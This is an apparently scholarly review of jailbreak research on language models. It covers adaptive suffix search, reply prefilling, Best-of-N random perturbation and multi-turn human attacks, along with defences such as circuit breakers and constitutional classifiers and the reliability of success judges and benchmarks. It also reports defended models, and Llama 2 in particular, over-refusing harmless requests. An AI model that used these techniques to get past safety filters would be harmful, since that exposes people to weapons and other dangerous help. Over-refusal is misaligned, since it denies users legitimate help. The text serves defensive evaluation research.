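Also in April 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion argued in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that researchers were underestimating how weak the models were because they tried the same fixed attacks on every model. Their method began with a hand-written prompt. Where a company revealed output probabilities, as OpenAI had done since December 2023, they added a suffix and changed it at random, without using gradients, keeping any change that made an agreeable first word more likely. For a difficult request, they could start the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

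The table shows results on 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-4 scored the attacks, and only the highest score counted as a success. The results for GPT-4o come from a later revision of the paper.

| Target model | Standard prompt alone | Best attack fitted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 2 chat (7B) | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 0% | 100% |
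| R2D2 (7B) | 8% | 100% |

R2D2 is the clearest example of why it mattered to adapt attacks to the model. Its developers had trained it to resist GCG, which worked on only 6% of requests in earlier tests. Adding a random search to the standard prompt raised this only to 12%. A prompt with a different structure, which included an example of a harmful answer, worked on 90% without any search. R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse prompts that looked like a request followed by a suffix. The same prompt did worse on other models, including Llama 2.

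Anthropic did not reveal token probabilities, but its API let customers write the opening words of Claude's reply. Using this feature, the researchers reported a 100% success rate on every version of Claude they tried, including Claude 3 Opus, on which suffixes built for GPT-4 had never worked. The result fits the later finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Claude 2.1 was the hardest to attack, requiring up to 100 restarts, and GPT-4 wrongly classified some of its replies as jailbreaks.

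No single technique worked well on every model. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that testing a model against even a large collection of fixed attacks can greatly overestimate its robustness, as researchers had already found with image classifiers.

### How repetition raises a success rate

Many of these results depended on repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

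$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 0.02$ chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. A model that refuses 98% of the time can therefore look safe in a test with one attempt per request and very unsafe in a test with 100.

An average success rate of 2% doesn't always lead to 87%, however. Suppose half the requests in a test have a 4% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have none. The average for a single attempt is still 2%, but after 100 attempts it is

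$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-0.96^{100}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 \approx 0.49.$$

Converting a success rate for one attempt into a rate for many, or the reverse, therefore requires knowing how much the requests differ in difficulty.

PAIR's results in the Crescendo paper show the same effect. PAIR succeeded on GPT-4 in 40% of runs, and for 76% of requests at least one of ten runs succeeded. The second figure would have been above 99% if every request had been equally difficult, so some requests must have been much harder than others. Repetition also accounts for much of the 92% success rate that Zeng and colleagues reported for persuasion on Llama 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that this rate fell to 46% with a single restart.

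The success rate over many attempts is a good guide to the risk from a persistent attacker, but the rate for one attempt is a better guide when a company limits how often people can try or bans users who keep trying.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that relied almost entirely on repetition. A program made random changes to a request, such as altering its capital letters or scrambling some characters, and sent the target up to 10,000 variants, stopping when one worked. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and people checked every reply that the automatic judge had flagged. A reply counted as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

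A single plain request worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6% of the time. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 altered attempts and on 78% within 10,000. With 10,000 attempts, it succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, on which the plain requests had never worked. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. Random changes to the look of a picture or the sound of a recording also worked on models that accept images or speech.

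Luck played a large part, since a successful prompt produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent it again. But the random changes also mattered, because 500 altered attempts succeeded on at least three times as many requests as 500 repetitions of the plain text. They suggested that the changes make the model's replies more varied, which makes an unusual reply more likely. Adding other jailbreaks could make each attempt more likely to work. For example, many-shot examples cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

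They fitted the results to another power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 attempts they could predict the success rate after 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average for text. They suggested that with enough attempts the method might eventually work on any request.

Differences in difficulty can produce such a curve even when no single request follows it. For one request, the chance that every attempt fails is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially. Now suppose that a test contains many requests whose values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unanswered after $N$ attempts is

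$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N \, dp = \frac{1}{N+1},$$

which for large $N$ is a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found this pattern in Best-of-N attacks. The curve for a whole set of prompts looked like a power law until only the hardest prompt remained, and then fell exponentially. With more prompts in the set, the change came later. The fitted curve therefore depends on the mix of requests as well as on the model, and it can't establish that every request will eventually succeed, because some may have a probability of zero.

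*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that Hughes and colleagues stopped working on each request after its first success, so they did not collect 10,000 independent attempts for each one. That probably made estimates of the exponent $b$ less reliable.

### Circuit breakers

In June 2024, Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed a defence against jailbreaks that had already got past a model's refusal, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They trained the model so that beginning to write harmful text would disrupt its activations and make it produce nonsense instead of an answer.

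The training used two sets of text: harmful passages $x_s$ and ordinary passages $x_r$, including examples of proper refusals. If $h$ stands for the original model's activations and $h'$ for those of the model in training, the method minimised

$$c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\big) + c_r \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert_2.$$

The cosine measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction, so the first term turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to their old direction. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ changed during training to put more emphasis on ordinary text towards the end. Since the method targets the harmful output, the developer does not need to know in advance which attack will produce it.

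Circuit breakers cut the average success rate on Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, nine of which were attacks. The success rate of GCG fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, and that of supplying the first words of the reply fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model did almost as well as before on standard tests of ability, but it refused 6.2% of harmless requests taken from real conversations, up from 2.2%. Gray Swan AI's Cygnet model, which combined circuit breakers with other controls, had an average attack success rate of 0.8%. The researchers limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

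A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) raised one of these attack success rates to 100%, from the 9.6% that Zou, Phan and colleagues had reported for their own version of the attack. The attack changes the numbers that represent the input inside the model, instead of the words. It requires the model's weights, so it does not directly threaten commercial chatbots, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to ordinary attacks. But the result showed that the original test had used a weak version of the attack.

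Best-of-N was a more practical threat because it needed only black-box access. It succeeded within 10,000 attempts on 52% of requests to the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, compared with 94% for a Llama model of the same size without them. The defence made the attack harder, but by much less than expected from the original figures.

### People against the new defences

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) describes a test of these defences against experienced human attackers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. The research team was from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and included Riley Goodside, whose examples had drawn attention to prompt injection two years earlier.

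The human attackers worked through a chat interface on 240 HarmBench requests. Each attempt could last up to 30 minutes, with no limit on the number of turns. If an attempt only partly succeeded, another person started from scratch, and a further person could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A jailbreak counted only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all accepted it.

For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, each limited to a single turn. In the automated column below, a request counts as a success if any of the six attacks worked. All four defences were built on Llama 3 8B.

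| Defence | Six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training (training while the model's activations are disturbed) | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA (training to refuse even partway through a harmful reply) | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0%, in its developers' tests | 70.4% |

Human attackers did better than automated attacks against all four defences. The results for the other three defences are more striking than those for DERTA, which had not withstood the automated attacks either. Cygnet's human and automated figures come from different experiments, possibly with different developer instructions, and Li and colleagues warned against comparing them directly. Cygnet did better than circuit breakers alone against automated attacks but worse against people, so a defence's ranking in automated tests may not predict its ranking in practice.

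The researchers also cautioned against treating the results as a direct comparison of people and machines. Only the human attackers could hold a conversation with the model, while some of the automated attacks had access to its weights. Human attacks also cost far more. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, which suggests that using several turns contributed at least as much to their success as using human attackers.

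A later experiment supports that reading. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that an automated version of Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on a model with circuit breakers. The automatic judge was sometimes unreliable, so the researchers repeated five of the attacks by hand to confirm that they worked.

Li and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to withhold it. In a total of 240 hours of work on 43 biosecurity questions, people recovered answers to 25.6 percentage points more of the questions than the six automated attacks combined. The human testers still found this model harder than the others, perhaps because they weren't biologists.

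The attackers' comments suggest that the defences also made the models less useful, which success rates don't measure. One said that the circuit-breaker model could break down into gibberish on a general question about medicine if its answer mentioned disease. Another said that, as an ordinary user, they wouldn't want to use any of the protected models. These are the impressions of a few people who spent their days provoking refusals, but they fit the rise in refusals that Zou, Phan and colleagues had measured.

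### Filters around the model

Anthropic put separate models, called classifiers, around the chatbot to check its inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). The developers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They varied the examples with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. One classifier checked the user's input, and another read the reply as the chatbot wrote it and could stop it at any token.

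Anthropic wanted to stop universal jailbreaks that would give detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a narrower aim than preventing all jailbreaks. A person without training would need correct answers to many separate questions to make such a weapon, so an attack that worked only occasionally would be of limited use.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated from usage records that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six answers with detail similar to an unprotected model's. One reported jailbreak had looked like a complete success, but it exploited a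 programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals in ordinary use of Claude by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so they don't show that the later version was equally secure.

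In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that stronger adaptive attacks had bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Andriushchenko and colleagues had described the same problem in 2024. Researchers must fix a defence's design before publishing it, and an attacker can then study the defence and choose an attack to suit. Testing a defence only against attacks that predate it does not account for this advantage.

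In January 2026, Anthropic's own researchers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also reported a weakness in the company's system. Their paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, showed that attackers could disguise requests and replies so that the separate input and output filters missed them. The disguises often made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The researchers still considered the weakness serious, because this effect varied so much that attackers could probably find disguises that weakened the model less.

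The researchers replaced the separate filters with a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Testers now had eight forbidden questions, and the researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Rate per 1,000 queries |
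|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |

The single classifier's rate is less than half the older system's, but it is based on only two cases. If the two systems had been equally easy to attack, chance alone would have produced a result this favourable about a quarter of the time. The five cases in the last row make the improvement more believable, although those testers had somewhat different questions and rewards.

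The final version reduced computation further by running the initial check on the chatbot's own activations, which the chatbot computes anyway. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the chatbot to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

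Such a result depends on who does the testing. The testers in the bounty programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the last row of the table, but Cunningham and colleagues added in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some after a great deal of work with automated tools. The tests also covered only weapons that could cause mass casualties, so they don't measure how well Claude resists jailbreaks for fraud, harassment or other kinds of harm.

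## How researchers decided that an attack had worked

In the earliest jailbreak studies, researchers read the model's replies and judged for themselves which attacks had succeeded. In mid-2023 many began checking replies against a list of refusal phrases, and by the end of that year they were increasingly using another language model to judge them. These shortcuts allowed much larger experiments but also changed what counted as a success.

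### From hand labels to refusal phrases

In 2023, Wei and colleagues labelled all the model replies in their study by hand, as did Yong and colleagues in their test of rare languages. Human labellers can tell an answer from an evasion, but they are slow and expensive. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues hired five people to score replies, and their $2,500 budget covered 1,361 replies, far fewer than the 50,000 queries a single GPTFuzzer experiment could use.

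Zou and colleagues used a method that took much less work in their GCG paper. They listed phrases that usually appear in refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of them. The absence of these phrases was only a sign that the model had tried to comply, which is what Zou and colleagues wanted to measure. Gibberish passes the test, as does a reply that politely changes the subject. The test can also count a successful attack as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) prints a version of the list with 37 entries, including "never" and "is not". Under that version, a complete set of harmful instructions would count as a refusal if it contained the word "never", as in "never skip a step".

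Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing the length at which replies were cut off could change an attack's measured success by up to 30%, probably in part because a longer reply has more chances to include a listed phrase. Earlier papers had not used a standard length.

### AdvBench

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a set of requests in two parts. The first has 500 harmful strings, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second has 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions, and any attempt to carry one out counts. (Later papers count 520 behaviours.)

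AdvBench came out just as the field was starting to grow, and it became the default dataset. Wan and colleagues found it was the most reused dataset in the 76 papers they reviewed. Tests of PAIR, TAP, persuasion attacks, Crescendo and the adaptive attacks of 2024 all used sets of 50 AdvBench requests, and several later benchmarks borrowed from it.

The behaviours are repetitive and sometimes odd. Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask for instructions for making a bomb, so an attacker who finds one good way to ask about bombs gets credit for nearly 5% of the set. They also noted a request for an eco-terrorism plan to damage the environment, apparently written by a language model that had misunderstood the term. The PAIR researchers chose their 50 requests to avoid duplicates, but with so few, each one changes the success rate by two percentage points.

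Many answers to the test requests are also easy to find online. One of HarmBench's researchers searched Google and found answers to half of 20 random AdvBench requests. This matters for estimating how much a jailbreak helps a criminal, but much less for testing refusal, because a model trained to withhold information has failed if it provides that information, even if a search engine would too.

### One set of replies, three success rates

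Suppose an attack produces 100 replies, and 80 of them contain no refusal phrase. Of those 80, 30 say nothing useful, 20 give wrong instructions, and 30 answer the request correctly. Phrase matching gives a success rate of 80%. A judge that counts only useful answers gives 30%. A third judge might count any real attempt, right or wrong, and give 50%.

Some of these judges measure whether the model avoided refusing, others whether it was willing to help, and others whether the attacker got any help. If a paper reports only "success", readers can't tell which of these was measured.

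The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second attack gets only 50 replies without a refusal phrase, but 45 of them are correct and useful. The first attack scores higher by phrase matching, 80 to 50, even though it produced fewer useful replies, 30 to 45.

### The benchmarks of 2024

In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different ways of testing attacks in earlier papers, and few attacks had been tested in more than one of them. Three groups published benchmarks between February and April. HarmBench and StrongREJECT came first, followed by JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), whose team included the lead researcher on PAIR.

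| | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 510, of which 110 include a picture | 313 | 100, each with a harmless counterpart |
| Judge | Llama 2 (13B), trained for the task | GPT-4o mini with a scoring guide, or a small model trained on such scores | Llama 3 (70B) with written instructions |
| What counts | A clear attempt, even if it is wrong | A score from 0 to 1 for useful detail | A yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply meets the harmful goal |
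| Length of reply | 512 tokens | – | 150 tokens |

HarmBench deliberately counts an attack as successful if the model attempts the harmful task, even if the attempt fails. When a model writes malicious code that doesn't run, the researchers attribute the failure to its programming ability, and they wanted to measure only its safety training. For copyrighted text, they used a stricter test that checks whether the reply contains the protected words.

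For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked well on all the models. Anthropic's 2022 study had found that larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but HarmBench showed no such link within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The differences between families were large, which suggests that training matters more than size.

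StrongREJECT tries to measure what an attacker would gain. Its judge decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, from 1 to 5. The score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

In StrongREJECT, a refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that agrees to help but says nothing specific or convincing. A reply rated 3 on one of those two qualities and 4 on the other scores 0.625. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that labellers could check the replies and publishing them would create no new danger. StrongREJECT is therefore a better test of the quality of an answer than of whether a model reveals rare and dangerous knowledge.

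JailbreakBench focused more on making results reproducible. It fixed the model versions and settings, kept a public leaderboard, and stored the attack prompts, which many earlier papers had withheld. It also barred attackers from using the official judge during their search, to keep them from tailoring attacks to the judge's mistakes.

Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Llama 2's low attack success rates in 2023 and 2024 therefore came from a model that also refused many innocent users.

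### How well the judges matched people

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared the verdicts of six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts, who agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The test used 200 replies to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False alarms | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
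| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The figure for phrase matching is a little unfair because the test included 100 harmless examples, which an ordinary jailbreak test would not. A helpful answer to a harmless request naturally contains no refusal, so phrase matching can mistake it for a jailbreak. The percentages imply that the experts found 110 jailbreaks and that phrase matching wrongly flagged 122 of the other 190 replies. Up to 100 of these false alarms could have come from the harmless examples, but at least 22 must have come from the 90 failed attacks, which is still a lot. The harmless examples also account for many of the false alarms from HarmBench's classifier.

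Souly and colleagues tested nine judges on their 1,361 labelled replies, which came from 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated the human score by 0.48 on average and PAIR's judge by 0.15. HarmBench's classifier and the main StrongREJECT judge were both within about 0.01 of the human score on average. When the researchers ranked the jailbreaks by their success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation between the phrase-matching and human rankings was −0.39, so attacks that ranked higher by phrase matching tended to rank lower by human score. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier, and 0.85 and 0.90 for the two versions of StrongREJECT. Since the researchers designed both their judge and the labelling task around usefulness, judges built for other purposes were at some disadvantage.

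### Do jailbroken answers get worse?

Souly and colleagues began to doubt the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for Scots Gaelic prompts on GPT-4 when they tried to reproduce it. The published example was cut short and seemed to show the start of bomb-making instructions. The full replies that Souly and colleagues got were mostly vague or incoherent and contained nothing an attacker could use.

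"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" (2024) tested the hypothesis that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing to answer. A safety-trained model's answers to harmful requests couldn't settle this, because a poor answer might reflect either reluctance or inability. The researchers therefore designed two experiments in which willingness should play no part. In the first, they tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers.

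The experiments are good evidence that some jailbreaks damage answers. They are weaker evidence of a trade-off between a jailbreak's effectiveness and the quality of the answers, because the researchers identified refusals by matching phrases. A jailbreak that garbles a model's replies will also remove the refusal phrases, so it will appear both effective and harmful to quality, even if it made the model no more likely to comply.

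PAIR and persuasion, which use ordinary language, were among the few attacks that drew detailed answers. Only two of the 37 jailbreaks averaged above 0.5 out of 1 on GPT-4o, but an attacker who could pick the best one for each request would have averaged 0.95.

Anthropic's 2026 tests of disguised requests also found losses, but their size varied too much between attacks for developers to rely on them for protection.

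### Seventeen attacks, eight defences

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions in 16 categories. They counted an attack as successful only if a GPT-4 model judged that the reply added something to the question, gave what the attacker wanted, and contained some of the requested content or showed a willingness to provide it. In an earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), this method matched human labels on 94.84% of 640 replies.

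The researchers then added eight defences, first one at a time, then all together. The table gives average success rates for some of the attacks. DrAttack splits a request into fragments and replaces sensitive words with innocent-looking ones. Prompt Guard is a small Meta model that detects jailbreak prompts.

| Attack | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
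| Adaptive attack (Andriushchenko) | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (Liu, Xu) | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 4% | 29% | 4% |

The strongest attack became useless once a small detector was in place, because it starts from a fixed, human-written template that is easy to recognise. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt each time and lost much less of their effectiveness. Chu and colleagues concluded that researchers should give more attention to attacks that don't start from known jailbreaks.

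That conclusion probably holds for attackers who copy existing prompts, but it is less certain for attackers who adapt. A zero in the last column means that the previous year's prompts failed, and those prompts had been written to beat the models, not the detectors. Andriushchenko and colleagues had argued that an attacker should adjust to each new defence.

Without any attack, the models answered 42% of the questions, from 3% of those about illegal activities to 94% of those in which the user wanted to conceal the use of AI. An attack that averaged 60% may therefore have added little in categories where the models already answered most questions. On Llama 3.1, some attacks did worse in those categories than asking directly, because the model detected the jailbreak and refused a question it would otherwise have answered. AutoDAN and GCG ran only on the five open-weight models, so their averages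 cover a different set of models from the other attacks' averages.

### The same replies under different judges

Three papers from 2026 examined the judges more directly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using 50 AdvBench requests. Translation into rare languages ranked first among the attacks when judged by phrase matching, at 96.0%, and last when judged by StrongREJECT's scoring guide, at 2.7%. The researchers read one set of 50 replies from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

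This shows that a judge can be completely wrong about whether an attack worked when a model fails in an unexpected way. It does not refute the original result on GPT-4, because small models handle these languages poorly. In JailbreakRadar's tests, the Zulu attack worked on 76% of questions for GPT-4 and 8% for Llama 2.

Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the Vicuna model under different limits on the number of attempts. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction, and the other attack repeatedly rewrites it. When DeepInception had one attempt and the rewriting attack had up to 25, the rewriting attack succeeded more often, by 64% to 32%. When each had at most five, DeepInception succeeded more often, by 66% to 16%. The second test also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

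In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. Five of the judges need a general-purpose model, and Mu used the same one for all five. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier. JADES's developers had created that set, but JADES also came first on the other one, which a rival team had made.

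JailbreakBench's judge did noticeably worse, although Mu ran its instructions on a different model from the one its developers chose. It was right on 85.5% of the second set, but only 73 of those 330 replies were jailbreaks, so a judge that labelled every reply a failure would have been right on 78%. More than a third of the replies that JailbreakBench's judge identified as successful attacks were not jailbreaks.

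In a November 2026 review, Wan and colleagues examined where definitions of success had come from. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they read, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to the model used as a judge. They had searched for papers that described their work as red teaming, so the counts may not hold for jailbreak research as a whole.

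One group of researchers gave eight judges the same 1,040 replies to GCG attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found similar success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. HarmBench's classifier missed many fake news stories and reviews, and its rates of 4.4% and 1.9% make Llama 3 look safer than Llama 2. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, and it gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, which make Llama 3 look more dangerous.

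Phrase matching did fairly well here, with 27 false alarms and seven misses, because most of the replies were plain refusals. It does worst on attacks that leave a model confused. Under all eight judges, removing the refusal direction from the models' activations beat GCG by at least 58 percentage points. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they mean by harm, check the judge against some human labels, and try a second judge before drawing conclusions.

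### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that these troubles have more fundamental causes than a poor choice of judge. In their view, adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for images, where a decade of earlier research had already made only slow progress. The 2026 version of their paper is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

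The problem is harder to define and solve for chatbots than for image classifiers, because "harmful" has no formal definition and attackers may write anything. A program can search for the worst possible image, and a defender can train against what it finds or prove that no small change will fool the classifier. In the human tests of 2024, people still found better attacks on chatbots than programs did, so defenders had no reliable way to search for the worst case. Automated attackers have improved since. Proofs require a limited set of attacks, and erase-and-check, for example, covers only added tokens.

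Attacks and defences are hard to evaluate reliably. Rando and colleagues point out that an attack can fool the judge as well as the target, and that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat an experiment on the same system.

They answer four objections:

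- **Researchers are finally working on the real problem.** Limits on how far an image could change were always artificial. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be why the work looks harder, but they doubt that a field can solve the full problem if it can't solve simplified versions.
- **Jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because some outputs are wrong in any context.** An image classifier must still recognise real cats, whereas a chatbot need never explain how to build a bomb. But an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions, so it is hard to say what the model must never write.
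- **Layers of filters may reduce the risk enough.** They do protect users, but a complicated and secret system is hard for outsiders to test properly.
- **Newer models are already harder to attack.** Rando and colleagues think this is probably true of typical attacks. They see little improvement against the best ones.

The last point is the most important, and Anthropic's work on classifiers is the best evidence against Rando and colleagues' pessimism. Anthropic defined the attacker's goal as getting detailed answers to a fixed list of questions about weapons, which is much better defined than "harmful output". This allowed Anthropic to compare successive systems, although outsiders can't repeat the test in full. Rando and colleagues recommend working on narrower problems that researchers can state exactly, and that seems to have helped here.

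### Which comparisons are sound

Success rates from different papers are mostly not comparable, even when the papers seem to describe the same experiment. The PAIR paper and JailbreakBench both report PAIR's results on the same 100 requests, with Mixtral as the attacker. The PAIR paper gives 88% for Vicuna, 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for GPT-4. JailbreakBench gives 69%, 71% and 34%. Differences in the judge, the model versions or luck in the search could explain the gaps, which are as large as many of the improvements that papers claimed for new attacks.

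Comparisons within one paper are much safer, provided that the judge, the requests and the number of attempts stayed the same and the difference is large. Two examples are GCG's very large lead over the older GBDA method on Vicuna and the sharp fall in success when Shen and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on OpenAI's November 2023 model. Even then, a judge may be biased towards one kind of reply, so comparisons are safest between attacks that produce similar text. Phrase-matching scores for cipher or translation attacks, for example, can hardly be compared with those for role play.

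Some findings also recur across studies that used different judges. Vicuna was easier to attack than Llama 2 in HarmBench, JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, and under all three of Nguyen and colleagues' judges. The ranking is therefore sound for most of the fixed attacks of the period, but it doesn't extend to adaptive ones. In JailbreakBench's tests, Andriushchenko and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna and 90% of requests to Llama 2.

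## Why the field grew so fast

At the start of 2023, new papers on attacking language models appeared only occasionally. By 2025, researchers were publishing at least one a day on average. Nobody has counted them all, and two reviews from 2026 that tried to measure the growth have serious gaps.

### Counting the papers

For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) started with 932 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work before or instead of formal publication. They took the list from a database run by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list the attacks each paper described, leaving out those that tamper with a model's training. The table covers the 863 papers with at least one listed attack. Its last column counts the attacks a paper presented as its own.

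| Period | Papers | Attacks mentioned | Presented as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 (27%) |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 (19%) |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 (15%) |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 (17%) |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 (18%) |
| January–June 2026 (incomplete) | 259 | 1,752 | 357 (20%) |

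The last row is incomplete because the researchers consulted the database in April 2026. The first row is certainly too low, because at least five papers on the subject appeared in that half-year, by Kang, Wolf, Liu, Rao and Carlini, each with colleagues. Iyer and colleagues also found that their collection contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in another survey. Promptfoo doesn't publish its rules for including papers, and the collection leans towards recent work. The growth is real, but the table probably exaggerates how steep it was.

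Iyer and colleagues sorted the attacks into five kinds and added a group for methods of finding attacks, such as GCG and PAIR. A paper can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of attack | Papers | Distinct attacks | Share of mentions presented as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 | 1,350 | 22% |
| Methods for finding attacks | 606 | 492 | 11% |
| Prompt injection | 192 | 267 | 31% |
| Extracting private information | 55 | 84 | 40% |
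| Making a service slow, costly or useless | 49 | 103 | 34% |
| Interfering with how a model generates text | 44 | 62 | 42% |

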